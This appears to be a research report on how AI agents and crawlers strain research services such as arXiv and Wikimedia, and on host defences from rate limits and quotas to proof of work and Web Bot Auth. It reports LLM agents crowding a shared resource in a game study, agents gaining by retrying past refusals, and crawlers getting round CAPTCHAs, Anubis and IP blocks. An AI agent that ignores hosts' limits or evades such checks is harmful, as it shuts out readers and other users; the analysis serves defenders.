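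An agent can request an OpenAlex key itself by sending its user's email address, but the key works only after the user clicks a link in an email. OpenAlex rejects obvious placeholders and addresses named after agents, such as those beginning with "claude@", and limits how many keys one network or email domain can request in a day. These checks are better than accepting any address, but they tie a key to a mailbox, and one person can have many.

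Wikimedia introduced hourly limits in March 2026 because about a third of its API requests came from clients that did not identify themselves. A day after the first limits took effect, Piotr Gackowski, a volunteer who makes more than 100,000 edits a month, complained that two tools he relied on had effectively stopped working. Kinzler (2026), an engineer at Wikimedia, replied that the Foundation did not want to break such tools but could not tell them apart from commercial scrapers, so they would have to either require users to log in or run on Wikimedia's servers.

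Logging in also has a downside for the host. Wikimedia's earlier policy advised programs not to log in because its cache handles anonymous requests better. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) says the Foundation doesn't expect the change to have much effect and plans to improve caching for logged-in clients.

The Environmental Data Initiative (EDI), a repository for ecological data, has ended anonymous use of its API. In *Authentication Now Required for API Access*, Servilla (2026) cites continuing denial-of-service attacks and "unfettered scraping" as the reasons. Since 30 July, users have had to sign in through Google, Microsoft, GitHub or ORCID, a registry of researchers. The profile is free, but older scripts that download EDI's data through the API won't work until someone adds a login or key.

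### Fewer, larger requests

A client can often get the same data with fewer requests. NCBI lets programs upload a list of thousands of record numbers and then download several hundred records at a time. Fetching 10,000 records one by one at three requests a second takes nearly an hour, while downloading them in batches of 500 takes 20 requests.

Repositories have had a method for copying whole catalogues since the early days of open access. The Open Archives Initiative Protocol for Metadata Harvesting (OAI-PMH) grew out of a meeting in Santa Fe in October 1999, and its first version appeared in January 2001. The protocol provides *metadata*, such as titles, authors and abstracts, but not the papers themselves.

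A harvester first requests the whole list. The server sends part of it with a *resumption token*, a code that the harvester returns to get the next part. The harvester can therefore request only one part at a time. Later it asks only for records that have changed since its last visit. An overloaded server can reply with a 503 status code and a waiting time.

On arXiv, new records become available at about 10:30 p.m. Eastern time, Sunday to Thursday, according to arXiv's page *Open Archives Initiative (OAI)*. A university that keeps a copy of the catalogue can update it once a night, and its researchers and their agents can search the copy as often as they like without sending arXiv any requests. But the OAI protocol has no keyword search and can't select papers by submission date, and harvesting the whole catalogue makes little sense for an agent that needs three papers on one question. In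 May 2026, one user of arXiv's API argued that the practice of keeping local copies needed revising because everybody now used agents, and that arXiv should offer an interface made for agents.

OAI-PMH requests can also be large. arXiv warns that some dates contain very large numbers of records because of bulk updates. In April 2026, Atanas S. (2026) found that requests for some single days timed out after about three minutes, while others took a fifth of a second.

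### arXiv's API in 2026

arXiv's API limit is strict, yet in 2026 clients that stayed well within it still got errors. One early report came from a developer of an AI agent that reviews scientific literature. Sethupathi (2026) wrote in February that the agent had begun to get 429s although each client waited three or four seconds between requests. The errors came when several reviews ran at once, so together they may have exceeded the limit. Four clients that each wait four seconds send a request every second, three times the permitted rate. arXiv confirmed that it had changed its limits as total use changed.

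In May, lighter users complained too. Montgomery (2026) reported that the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian centre for theoretical physics, had a system for collecting arXiv papers that had suspended its updates after persistent refusals. The user in *API access blocked* (Anthony, 2026) was setting up a personal tool to fetch 25 results in each of five categories, once a day or once a week. Every request got a 429 error, though he thought an earlier malformed query might have contributed.

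On 14 May, arXiv acknowledged that its API was under very high load. Maltzan (2026), in *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*, wrote that arXiv would postpone any increases in its rate limits while it worked on stability. arXiv also planned to replace the API platform at some point and would probably introduce API keys then.

The errors got worse at the end of the month. The user Mohammed Mehdi reported that requests within the limit kept failing. He repeated one query many times until he got an answer, which the cache then served, but other queries still failed. On 3 June, Maltzan (2026), in *Rate limit issue*, attributed several days of trouble to an increase in traffic. arXiv had limited the new traffic, and he expected the API to work normally again. Two days later, users were still getting 429 errors, including one who had waited five minutes between requests.

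arXiv then explained that it had two rate limits. One was the familiar limit, and the other was a more recent one for the system as a whole, which returned the words "rate exceeded". It had already increased capacity, and it finished repairing the second limit that afternoon.

A system-wide limit works like one token bucket shared by all clients. If clients send four times as many requests as the bucket allows, each request has about a one-in-four chance of succeeding. Someone who looks up a single paper will probably get an error, while a program that retries constantly will get through after four attempts on average. The clients that add most to the load are therefore more likely to get through, as Mehdi's repeated query suggests. A separate bucket for each client avoids this, but the total load can still rise as more clients arrive.

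The problem also affected users of Zotero, a free reference manager that imports papers through arXiv's API. In *Bug Report*, a thread on Zotero's forum, one user wrote that imports from arXiv had failed more often than not for two weeks, and another guessed that AI-driven requests were the cause. arXiv hasn't said who sent the new traffic, but several people who asked it for higher limits that spring were building AI research tools.

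Some clients may have caused some of their own 429 errors by how they sent their queries. Lukas Schwab, who tests software that uses the API, found that arXiv's cache answers queries sent in the web address (GET requests) but not those sent in the body of a message (POST requests). Repeated POST queries therefore got 429 errors much sooner.

After the June repair, users reported another wave of 429 errors in September, which arXiv said was over on the 15th. In early October, staff were again answering users who had received errors while well within the limit.

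### Rules for agents on university clusters

University computing centres, which know whose account each agent runs under, can set more detailed rules. The Center for High Throughput Computing at the University of Wisconsin–Madison allows agents on its login nodes to edit scripts, explain errors and prepare jobs. They may not run large computations there, install large software environments, search or change huge numbers of files, work unattended for long periods, or query the job queue in tight loops. Frequent scheduler queries by Harvard's agents suggest that the last rule is needed.

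CHTC suggests putting such rules in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which many coding agents read when they start. Like robots.txt, the file works only if the program obeys it. CHTC warns that users still have to review what their agents do. It holds users responsible for the results and does not accept "The agent did it" as an excuse.

Purdue University's computing centre, RCAC, relies more on technical limits. RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* requires agents to send any substantial computation to the cluster's scheduler with an explicit time limit, so a forgotten job will eventually stop. Users must make their agents ask before deleting files or cancelling other people's jobs, and must keep passwords and keys out of the agents' reach. RCAC also publishes settings that block the most dangerous commands in popular agent programs. Staff may stop an agent without notice if it disrupts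 the system.

Neither centre sets a numerical limit on how often an agent may query the scheduler. An agent that checked its job every ten seconds would send 8,640 queries a day, and its user could reasonably argue that this wasn't a tight loop.

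## Do these mechanisms hold when there are very many agents?

arXiv's three-second limit was once advice for people who wrote small scripts. When Silk (2013) asked on arXiv's API mailing list how often a program could send queries, a reply quoted the manual, which encouraged programmers to "play nice" and wait three seconds between calls. A client that does so sends a third of a request per second. If 10,000 clients do so at once, they send about 3,300 requests a second, roughly a third of the page-view rate of all Wikimedia's projects together, and every one of them is obeying the rule.

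The limit caps each client's request rate, but not the number of clients. A server that can handle 100 requests a second can serve 300 clients sending requests as fast as the limit allows. With 10,000 clients, the host would have to make each one wait 100 seconds between requests to protect the server, and an agent that needed 50 pages would take nearly an hour and a half. The wait would be just as long with only 20 clients, because a fixed limit doesn't adjust to the load.

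Agents usually pause while the model reads and decides, so 10,000 of them would rarely all send requests at the maximum rate. Multiplying the number of tasks by the requests per task gives a better estimate of a full day's load. If agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and each task takes 30 requests, the host gets three million requests, or about 35 a second on average. A limit of one request every three seconds spreads each agent's 30 requests over a minute and a half without reducing their number. The number of tasks can also grow when asking becomes easier. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study of Boston, where reports to the city rose 33% after it introduced an app for requesting municipal services. If agents made research questions so easy to ask that people asked ten times as many, the average would be about 350 requests a second, even if every agent kept to the limit.

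Congestion control limits the total, because every sender slows down when the link they share is full. But it works less smoothly as the number of senders grows. Under Floyd and Fall's formula for TCP, doubling the number of connections on a link roughly quadruples the share of packets lost. Web clients that used the same method would have a similar problem. Suppose 10,000 clients share the server that handles 100 requests a second, and each raises its rate by one request a minute when it sees no sign of overload. Together they add 167 requests a second in a single step, which is more than the server's capacity. The clients would need to take smaller steps when there are more of them, but no client has a count of the others.

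### One operator, many clients

The effect of a per-client limit also depends on what the host counts as a client. Operators can evade a limit by spreading their requests over many addresses, but defining a client is hard even when everyone is honest. Suppose a company runs agents for 10,000 customers. If arXiv treats the company as one client, the customers share one request every three seconds, so each gets a turn about every eight hours. If it instead counts each customer separately, it could again receive 3,300 requests a second.

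The Perimeter Institute's trouble with arXiv in May 2026 shows how this can happen with ordinary software. Montgomery wrote that the institute collected papers through Symplectic, a commercial product whose maker recommended asking arXiv for a higher limit. That advice was reasonable for one customer, but if every institution using the software collected papers separately and got a higher limit, arXiv would send many of the same records repeatedly to well-behaved clients.

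### Agents that start from nothing

Rate limits and backoff both depend on a client's past requests, and a new agent has none. A token bucket normally starts full, so with the 20-token bucket described earlier, 10,000 new agents could send 200,000 requests at once without any being refused. Backoff also resets with each new agent. If an agent that has reached a 64-second wait between attempts finishes or crashes, the next agent starts at one second.

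Penalties such as NCBI's blocks also come too late to deter an agent that exists for ten minutes. They might deter its operator, but only if the host can trace the agent's behaviour to the operator.

A host could adapt TCP's slow start by giving each new client a nearly empty token bucket that grows as the client behaves well. That would reduce the initial burst, although 10,000 new clients with one token each could still send 10,000 requests at once. It would also slow down a person's first visit, because the browser may need a dozen files to display one page.

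### Agents that act in step

A large crowd is fairly predictable if its members act independently. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for what happens when they don't. If each of N agents sends a request in a given second with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of the total number of requests is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

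If 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of sending a request in any given second, they send an average of 100 requests a second. If they act independently, the standard deviation is about 10, and a server with room for 130 requests a second would be overloaded about 0.2% of the time. A correlation of only 0.01 between agents raises the standard deviation to 100. The same server would then be overloaded more than a quarter of the time, if the correlation arises because all the agents' chances rise and fall together (following a beta distribution).

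Agents may visit the same site at the same time for many reasons. Thousands of them may run the same model in the same software with the same default waiting times. If their users have asked for new physics papers, the best time to visit arXiv is just after 10:30 p.m. Eastern time, when new records become available. Random delays can spread out these visits, but they don't help if every agent has chosen to search the same database.

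### The capacity game

Mori and Johnson also tested language models in a game about a shared resource with a fixed number of places. In each round, every agent decides whether to request a place. An agent gains a point if it requests a place and there is room for everyone who requested one, or if it stays out and the resource is overloaded. Otherwise it loses a point. The agents know how many agents and places there are and see how many agents requested a place in recent rounds, usually the last five to ten, but they can't communicate.

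As a benchmark, Mori and Johnson used agents that choose at random, with the probability set so that average demand equals capacity. With three agents and one place, each requests with probability 1/3. The resource is overloaded if two or three agents request it:

- exactly two: 3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) = 6/27
- all three: (1/3)³ = 1/27

The sum is 7/27, or 25.9%. With four agents and two places, the probability of a request is 1/2 and the overload rate is 5/16, or 31.25%.

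Mori and Johnson's experiments consisted of 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds each. In some runs, they gave all the agents the same personality by describing it to them in a sentence or two.

| Game | Players | Overloaded rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents, two places | Random choice | 31.25% |
| | Smaller models | 53.8% |
| | Larger models | 72.5% |
| Three agents, one place | Random choice | 25.9% |
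| | Larger models, all cautious | 25% |
| | Larger models, all contrarian | 70% |
| | Larger models, all expecting recent trends to continue | 81% |
| | Larger models, all optimistic | 89% |

The scoring explains part of the crowding, because the agents' goal was to maximise their own points rather than to prevent overload. In the game with four agents, an agent that requests a place wins if at most one of the other three does, and an agent that stays out wins only if all three others request one. If everyone requests with probability p, the two choices are equally good when

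(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³,

which gives p ≈ 0.65. Three or more agents then make requests in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to what selfish players who chose at random would produce, and the larger models were worse.

It is less clear that the agents acted in step. Mori and Johnson calculated a diversity score that equals 3 when three agents' choices are uncorrelated. The groups with a single personality scored between 2.88 and 2.98, while a control group that flipped coins scored 2.80. The optimists overloaded the resource mainly because each requested a place in nearly every round. A host has much the same problem, though, whether agents copy one another's timing or all make the same wrong guess about how busy the host is.

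These results are weak evidence of how large the problem would be on a real service. The groups had only three or four agents, and the runs with larger and smaller models also differed in personalities and in how the researchers added randomness. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are now several generations old, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Real agents can also wait a few seconds and try again, and a real server can hold requests in a queue.

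The 72.5% overload rate also doesn't fit another figure in the paper. Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with larger models into a group whose members made requests during an overload in 20.6% of rounds on average. An overload takes requests from at least three of the four agents, so with a 72.5% overload rate, the 20 agents would have made requests during an overload in at least 54% of rounds on average. The group's average would then be above 20.6% even if its other 23 members had never contributed to an overload. Either the two figures describe different runs or one of them is wrong.

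### An answer at any cost

Restraint did not benefit agents in the game. One group of 38 agents made requests in only a fifth of rounds, and their longest waits for a place averaged 73.5 rounds. Three of them never got a place in 100 rounds. If developers judge agents by whether they finish a task, the agents would learn not to hold back in this way.

The game at least took away a point for adding to an overload. An agent that searches the literature usually loses nothing when a repository slows down for other people. If a 40th paper would slightly improve its answer, the agent has a reason to fetch that paper even when the server is overloaded. A refusal may only encourage the agent to try again, which benefits it under a system-wide limit like arXiv's.

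Developers could reduce unnecessary requests by limiting how many an agent can make per task, or by lowering its score for making them. Many already limit how much text a model may process because they pay for it, but arXiv doesn't charge them for searches.

### More requests and harder ones

Agents can also make each request more demanding. The best collection of examples comes from government offices, where Schmitz and colleagues looked for surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources had attributed to AI. They searched 12 countries, considered 2,288 services and kept 84 cases. Fifty involved more requests, 76 involved longer or more complicated ones (some letters to German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long), and 42 involved both. The number of requests was the whole problem in only eight cases, and a cap on numbers would have missed the problem entirely in 34.

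The proportions probably exaggerate the role of complexity. Officials can often recognise a long AI-written letter, but a rise in short online forms could have many causes, and the study excluded cases without a public mention of AI. It also doesn't show that AI caused the surges. In 87% of cases, the suspected mechanism was that a language model made the text easy to produce, typically for a person who then submitted it. The cases are therefore better evidence about the effects of easier writing than about the effects of autonomous agents on a web server.

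Still, a single request can put a heavy load on a research service, as with a catalogue search with 15 filters or a database query that runs for a minute. An agent limited to ten queries an hour has a good reason to make each one as broad as possible. Limits on server time, or on how many queries a client may run at once, deal with this better than limits on the number of requests.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

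arXiv has tried a quota under conditions that most hosts would envy, since people who submit papers have accounts and put their names on their work. It was also already strict with newcomers. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing one, and in May arXiv said it would ban people who submitted AI "slop" for a year, Gault (2026) reported for the technology news site 404 Media.

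Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and volunteer moderators restrained the few people who far exceeded it. AI tools have changed that. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and these led to almost 9,000 support tickets. From 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris called the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

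Submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may have slowed growth, though. Adjusted for October's extra day, submissions rose only about 1% from September, compared with average growth of almost 3% a month over the previous two years. One month isn't enough to tell, especially since submissions may vary with the academic calendar.

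The total number of submissions could rise because a quota affects only the people who exceed it. If 30,000 people submitted papers in a month, a limit of two each would allow 60,000. Co-authors can also pool their quotas fairly easily, because a paper counts only against the person who submits it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expected large collaborations to have different members submit. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month between them.

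Avasthi (2026) objected that arXiv now lets its volunteers' time determine how much science people can publish there, even though someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory may produce more than two good papers a month. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit. This is a real drawback, but the moderators' time is still scarce.

Total submissions may also be the wrong measure of success. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors was sending many low-quality papers and using a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which delayed other people's papers by days or weeks. The quota could shorten those delays even if the total kept growing. Similarly, a limit on requests can stop a few clients from crowding out everybody else on a web service, but it can't make room for an unlimited number of moderate users.

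### Could a few operators do the pacing?

The number of agents would matter much less if a few companies ran most of them, as may well be true of consumer assistants. Each company could treat all its agents as one client, fetch each page once for all of them, and send the remaining requests at a pace the host can handle.

Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) built a small version of such a system in *HIVEMIND*. They had started 11 coding agents at once on a single Anthropic account, and three failed with connection errors. They concluded that Anthropic's server had enough capacity and that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

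HiveMind is a proxy, a program through which all the agents on a machine send their requests. It uses AIMD to limit the number of requests in progress, raising the limit by half a request at a time while replies are fast and halving it when they slow down or fail. It also repeats failed requests itself, with backoff and jitter, so the agents don't have to. If at least half of its recent requests fail, it refuses all requests for ten seconds and then tries one to see whether the server has recovered.

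| Simulated agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 10, with sudden delays | 60 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |

Agyemang and colleagues then repeated the test with 11 agents and switched off parts of HiveMind. Seven agents failed without the central retries, one failed without AIMD, and nine failed with only the limit on simultaneous requests. With the complete system, none failed this time, but two had failed in the main test of the same scenario, so a difference of one or two agents is weak evidence. Only the effect of the retries is large enough to trust.

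Even that effect depends heavily on the design of the test. The agents were simple programs that sent a series of requests to an imitation of a model company's API, and each one stopped at the first error it couldn't recover from. The test with 11 agents was meant to recreate the original incident, yet 73% of the simulated agents failed without HiveMind, compared with 27% of the real ones. Agyemang and colleagues also tried two real model servers on their own machines, where no agents failed with or without HiveMind because the servers queued excess requests.

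A private model API is also an easier case than a public research service. All of an account's requests pass through the proxy, and if they exceed the limit, the account's owner suffers. On arXiv, an operator that holds back its agents may just free capacity for someone else's. The results also show how many agents finished and how much of their work was wasted, but not how many requests reached the API, the number a host would most want to know.

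Pooling would still solve several of the problems that arise with separate agents. If five operators each raised their rate by one request a second, the total would rise by five requests a second, which a server with a capacity of 100 requests a second could easily absorb. When a host asked for a ten-second wait, the operator could hold back all its agents, including those that started a moment later. It could also spread their requests over time, so that they didn't all arrive at 10:30 p.m.

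Caching would also help, but only with pages that agents request more than once. Suppose an operator's agents make 300,000 page requests in a day, half for the same 5,000 pages and half for pages that are each requested once. If a stored copy lasts all day, the operator needs 5,000 fetches for the first half and 150,000 for the second, so the load falls by slightly less than half. To reduce it further, the operator could keep a bulk copy of the catalogue and run its agents' searches on its own machines.

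Pacing delays excess requests but doesn't eliminate them. If a host allows an operator ten requests a second and its agents generate 30, the operator's queue grows by 72,000 requests an hour, and an agent that joins the queue after the first hour waits two hours. The operator would have to turn down some tasks or give its agents fewer searches, and its customers would notice, particularly if a competitor didn't do the same.

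Many agents also don't send their web requests through a big company's servers. A coding agent on a researcher's laptop may get its instructions from a model in a data centre but fetch papers over the researcher's connection. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run agents on a model with downloadable weights. For these agents, the pacing would have to be in the software that people install, much as congestion control was in their operating systems. But when Agyemang and colleagues compared five widely used tools for running or building agents, including Claude Code and LangChain, they found that two had partial support for tracking rate limits and none adjusted to congestion.

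### How much non-compliance is too much?

Voluntary limits can survive some cheating, because the clients that comply can slow down to make up for those that don't. Let C be the load that a host can carry with acceptable delays, H the load from its human readers, and D the load that agents would send if nothing held them back. If a share u of D comes from agents that ignore every limit, the host can stay up only if

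H + uD < C.

A server that can carry 90 requests a second with acceptable delays, and whose readers need 20, has room for 70 from agents that ignore the limits. If agents want to send 100 requests a second, up to 70% of those requests can come from agents that ignore the limits. At 700 requests a second, the share can be at most 10%, and at 7,000 it can be at most 1%. A level of compliance that is high enough one year can therefore be far too low a few years later if demand grows. The 99% compliance needed at 7,000 requests a second is far higher than any level that tests of robots.txt at Duke University found among declared bots.

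Close to the threshold, the agents that comply get almost nothing, so their operators will be tempted to stop complying. Operators need a reason to continue, such as a fast bulk copy or a reserved share of capacity. Those that continue also have to apply limits to all their agents combined, slow down when a host asks, and account for how much work each request causes. Caches and local copies make compliance easier to sustain because they reduce D.

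Crossref may be fairly close to meeting these conditions, because many of its users identify themselves and it expected its stricter limits to affect very few of them. A university library whose heaviest clients are anonymous is far from meeting them.

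## Can hosts block or identify agents without shutting out people?

If a university library's heaviest clients are anonymous, it can't count on them to slow down, so it has to choose which requests to refuse. It will sometimes choose wrongly, and stricter defences turn away more of the readers and machines the service is meant for.

### Switching off costly features

The mildest defence keeps the collection open but stops anonymous visitors from using the functions that take the most computing. A library might require a login for heavily filtered searches, or limit how many filters anyone can combine. A catalogue with 20 on/off filters has about a million possible combinations, of which 60,460 use six filters or fewer. A limit of six would therefore remove 94% of the addresses that a crawler could request, and it would affect few readers if Casden is right that a person might apply half a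 dozen.

This limit would have let the University of North Carolina's library refuse at least 130,000 heavily filtered requests on the day in December 2024 when crawlers worked through its catalogue. The library could have refused them without running a search, because the filters are visible in the web address. Those requests were probably among the more demanding to process, but nobody has tested how much load the limit would have removed, and the crawlers could have continued with requests that combined fewer filters.

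This defence requires some programming by the host. A login requirement mainly hurts members of the public and researchers at other institutions, who have no account.

### Blocking addresses and networks

A firewall can drop requests from listed IP addresses before they reach the application, which takes almost no computing. The main burden is the staff time needed to keep the list current. In *Aggressive crawler bots* (2025), a thread on the mailing list for the repository software Dataverse, one manager described a swarm of bots that took the system down. The team gave the server more resources and blocked one particularly aggressive address. Things then settled down a bit, though either change could have been responsible.

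Blocking individual addresses fails when a crawler has many. *Actually stopping AI scrapers from taking down my server* (2025) describes scraping from what looked like two entire blocks of addresses at Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company. Each block contains 65,536 addresses. If each address sent one request an hour, the server would receive 36 requests a second, and no address would look busy. The server's owner therefore set a rate limit for each block as a whole and showed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, when a block exceeded the limit. This slowed the requests at first.

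The bots had gone away because the code repository was set to private and returned "not found" errors, although the owner had previously credited robots.txt with reducing the scraping. Because swarms often end by themselves, other hosts could easily make the same mistake and credit their latest defence.

Blocking a cloud company's network affects few readers, because hardly anyone browses from a data centre, though it can stop a researcher's script that runs on a rented server. Blocking is more likely to affect readers when a crawler uses residential proxies, which send its requests through home internet connections. A provider may later give a blocked address to another household, and mobile providers often put many customers behind one address, so the block can stop real readers while the crawler moves to another connection.

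Some hosts consider much broader blocks. At Wayne State University, IT staff looked into limiting access by location and asked the digital collections team to consider restricting access to people at the university, according to a message Carissimi forwarded to other archivists (*Dealing with increased bot traffic on Omeka sites?*, 2026). Either measure could greatly reduce load, but blocking a country would exclude every reader there, and restricting access to the university would close the collections to the public.

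The Texas Digital Library, which runs many repositories, first blocked bots one by one, then moved on to bigger servers, firewalls and finally checks on visitors' browsers. TCDL's *Battlebots for Repositories BOAF Notes* (2026), from a session at a Texas library conference, lists what failed: two security add-ons for its web server, a program that blocks IP addresses with suspicious activity in the logs, and Dataverse's own rate limits. Firewalls, browser checks and caching worked better.

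### CAPTCHAs and browser checks

A CAPTCHA might ask the visitor to pick out the pictures that contain a bicycle. CAPTCHAs are fairly cheap to add, because a host can use another company's service, but they take every reader's time. People who can't see the pictures need an alternative, which is often difficult too. Programs the host wants to let in, such as a search engine's crawler, can't get past a CAPTCHA unless the host exempts them.

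AI agents that can interpret pictures also weaken the test. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such challenges did not reliably stop agents that operate a browser.

An invisible check runs a script that looks for signs of automation in the browser, so readers don't have to solve a puzzle. It can still exclude people who turn scripts off or use an unusual browser. Librarians at the Texas session said these checks were working, but there was some evidence that they had become less effective.

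Better detection might help. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website with five small tasks and recorded visits by people, three traditional crawlers and six agent systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They looked at the timing of requests, how each client set up its encrypted connection, what information it sent about itself, and how it used the mouse and keyboard. By combining these signals, they identified every type of visitor with 100% accuracy.

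A library shouldn't expect the same result. The test covered a single site with a known set of agents, and operators who want to avoid detection can change how their software behaves. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed agents and false alarms, was only somewhat above 60% after three requests, and a user-triggered fetch usually ends after one. Even a small error rate matters on a busy site, since a check that wrongly flags 1% of 20,000 daily readers turns away 200 people a day.

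### Proof of work

*Proof of work* makes each client complete a small computation before it is served. Anubis, a free program that many open-source projects and some of UNESCO's digital repositories use, sends a new visitor a random string and a script. The script appends a number to the string and computes a *hash* of the result, which is an unpredictable scrambled value. It tries different numbers until a hash begins with the required number of zeros. The server checks the answer by computing a single hash, then gives the browser a cookie that lets it skip the test for a while.

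Hashes are written in hexadecimal, where each digit has 16 possible values, so the chance that a hash begins with d zeros is 1 in 16ᵈ. Zakaria (2026) therefore puts the average work at 16ᵈ hashes, or 65,536 for four zeros. About one in seven visitors needs more than twice the average.

The time this takes depends heavily on the software. A commenter on a technology forum, semiquaver, reported that an iPhone 17's browser computed about 100,000 hashes a second on a site that required six zeros. They then spent about ten minutes getting an AI to write a faster program, which computed more than 200 million a second on the same phone. The table gives the average times at those two speeds.

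| Zeros required | Average hashes | Phone's browser | Faster program, same phone | Faster program, a million solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.7 seconds | 0.3 milliseconds | 5.5 minutes |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 10 seconds | 5 milliseconds | 1.5 hours |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 2 minutes 48 seconds | 84 milliseconds | 23 hours |

If a large operator rented a computer of that speed for five cents an hour, a million solutions at the hardest setting would cost it a little over a dollar. A million phone users would together wait more than five years. The operator can also reuse each cookie for many pages. Raising the difficulty doesn't help, because it multiplies both sides' work by 16. Zakaria calls the result a "regressive tax" because people with slow devices wait the longest.

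Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton made a similar objection in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), when engineers hoped to stop spam by making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for every email. They estimated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be to hold back spammers who used hijacked computers. The two estimates were similar. Using data from a large internet provider, they found that puzzles this hard would stop significant numbers of legitimate senders from sending as much email as they did.

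Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in *Proof of Work Can Work* (2006) that proof of work can succeed even when spammers have cheap computing, if senders with a good reputation get easy puzzles and suspicious ones get hard ones. A web host could do the same, but it would need a way to recognise clients with a good reputation, and a first-time reader has no more of a record than a new agent does.

Computing puzzles may deter crawlers less effectively than spammers. In the forum discussion of flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, the commenter tptacek argued that these puzzles work against password guessing and spam because an attacker has to make millions of attempts for each success. A crawler succeeds nearly every time it fetches a page, so it does no more computation per page than a reader does.

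Anubis has still helped some hosts. Codeberg, a non-profit that hosts open-source code, said Anubis had blocked most scraping for several months, according to Scrappey, a company that sells scraping tools. By August 2025, many AI scrapers could solve the challenges. The hashing probably contributed little to the earlier success. A simple crawler that doesn't run scripts can't complete even a trivial puzzle, and its operator may not bother to rewrite it until enough sites use Anubis.

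AI companies' fetchers that don't run scripts also fail, so a reader who asks an assistant to summarise a paper may get nothing. People can lose access to pages they read with other tools, too. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy complained that Anubis had begun to block the way he accessed the Linux kernel's source code and mailing-list archive. In *Anubis*, he didn't object to the aim, since he runs his own blog on a tiny server and has had trouble with crawlers there.

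### Commercial filters

A host can also route visitors' requests through a company such as Cloudflare, which compares them with traffic to its other customers' sites and blocks or challenges the ones that look automated. This lets a small repository use information it could never collect itself, and keeps the blocked requests off its server. The Texas Digital Library considered Cloudflare but found it costly. The University of Texas installed a filter from another company, F5, through its central IT department. Neither case included request counts from before and after, so the claim that these filters work better than the alternatives rests mostly on their operators' experience.

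The filter company's default settings can decide who gets in. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on 1 July 2025, according to Crawlbase (2026), another seller of scraping tools. Filters can also stop programs the host would welcome. Amell (2025) quotes the software developer Eric Hellman, who wrote that Cloudflare's blocking had stopped the Internet Archive from saving pages of MIT Press, a major open-access publisher. If MIT Press lost those pages, readers would have no Internet Archive copy to fall back on.

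In the best count of how often sites block bots that identify themselves, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues visited 555 merchants' sites with two automated clients that used their real names and did not try to get around barriers. Neither client could read the home page at 105 sites, or 18.9%. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites. Research repositories have different reasons for blocking, so these percentages may not apply to them. But if bots lose access because they identify themselves, their operators have a reason to disguise them as browsers.

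### Harm to welcome machines

Many of the aggregators, search indexes and archives that repositories rely on can't pass a test designed for browsers. If a host puts a challenge in front of its whole site, for example, a harvester collecting the catalogue through OAI-PMH gets a page with a script instead of a list of records, and may stop updating its copy. To prevent this, the host has to remember to exempt the address that harvesters use.

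COAR's survey of repositories also found that their defences varied in effectiveness and that some kept out legitimate people and machines. UKSG reported in January 2026 that the main product of the task force that followed is a website, *Dealing with Bots*. The site covers nine common strategies, according to a post on a forum for data portals, *Managing bots on your CKAN sites?*. It explains how well each one works and lets managers add their own experience, rather than prescribing one defence for everyone.

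In *Dealing with AI Bots*, Goldenberg-Hart passed on to other librarians an announcement by COAR's director, Kathleen Shearer. Shearer wrote that there was no "silver bullet" and that she expected repositories to keep facing both welcome and unwelcome bots, with both often behaving in ways that cause problems. COAR also plans to recommend ways for repositories to support machine access.

Her caution makes sense because hosts can measure the benefit of a block much more easily than the harm. Requests and processor load fall immediately, but a reader who sees an error usually leaves without reporting it, and an aggregator may drop the repository's papers without telling anyone. A host could catch some mistaken blocks by checking a sample of refused requests and putting a contact address on the refusal page.

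### How Web Bot Auth works

Many wrongful blocks happen because a host can't verify who sent a request. *Web Bot Auth*, a proposed standard, lets an operator prove that a request comes from its software. The current draft is Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by engineers at Cloudflare and Google. The process has four steps:

1. The operator creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one, usually at a standard location on its own website.
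2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers the name of the host and the location of the public key, and it has an expiry time.
3. The host downloads the public key and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the key so that it doesn't have to download it again for the next request.
4. If the signature is valid, the host records the request under the key's location and can count it against that operator's quota.

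Anyone can put "Googlebot" in a user-agent string, but signing a request as Google requires Google's private key. The signature also stays valid when an agent's IP address changes, so a host could still recognise a web archive that moves to a new data centre. An operator can replace its keys without losing its identity, because the host stores the location of the keys.

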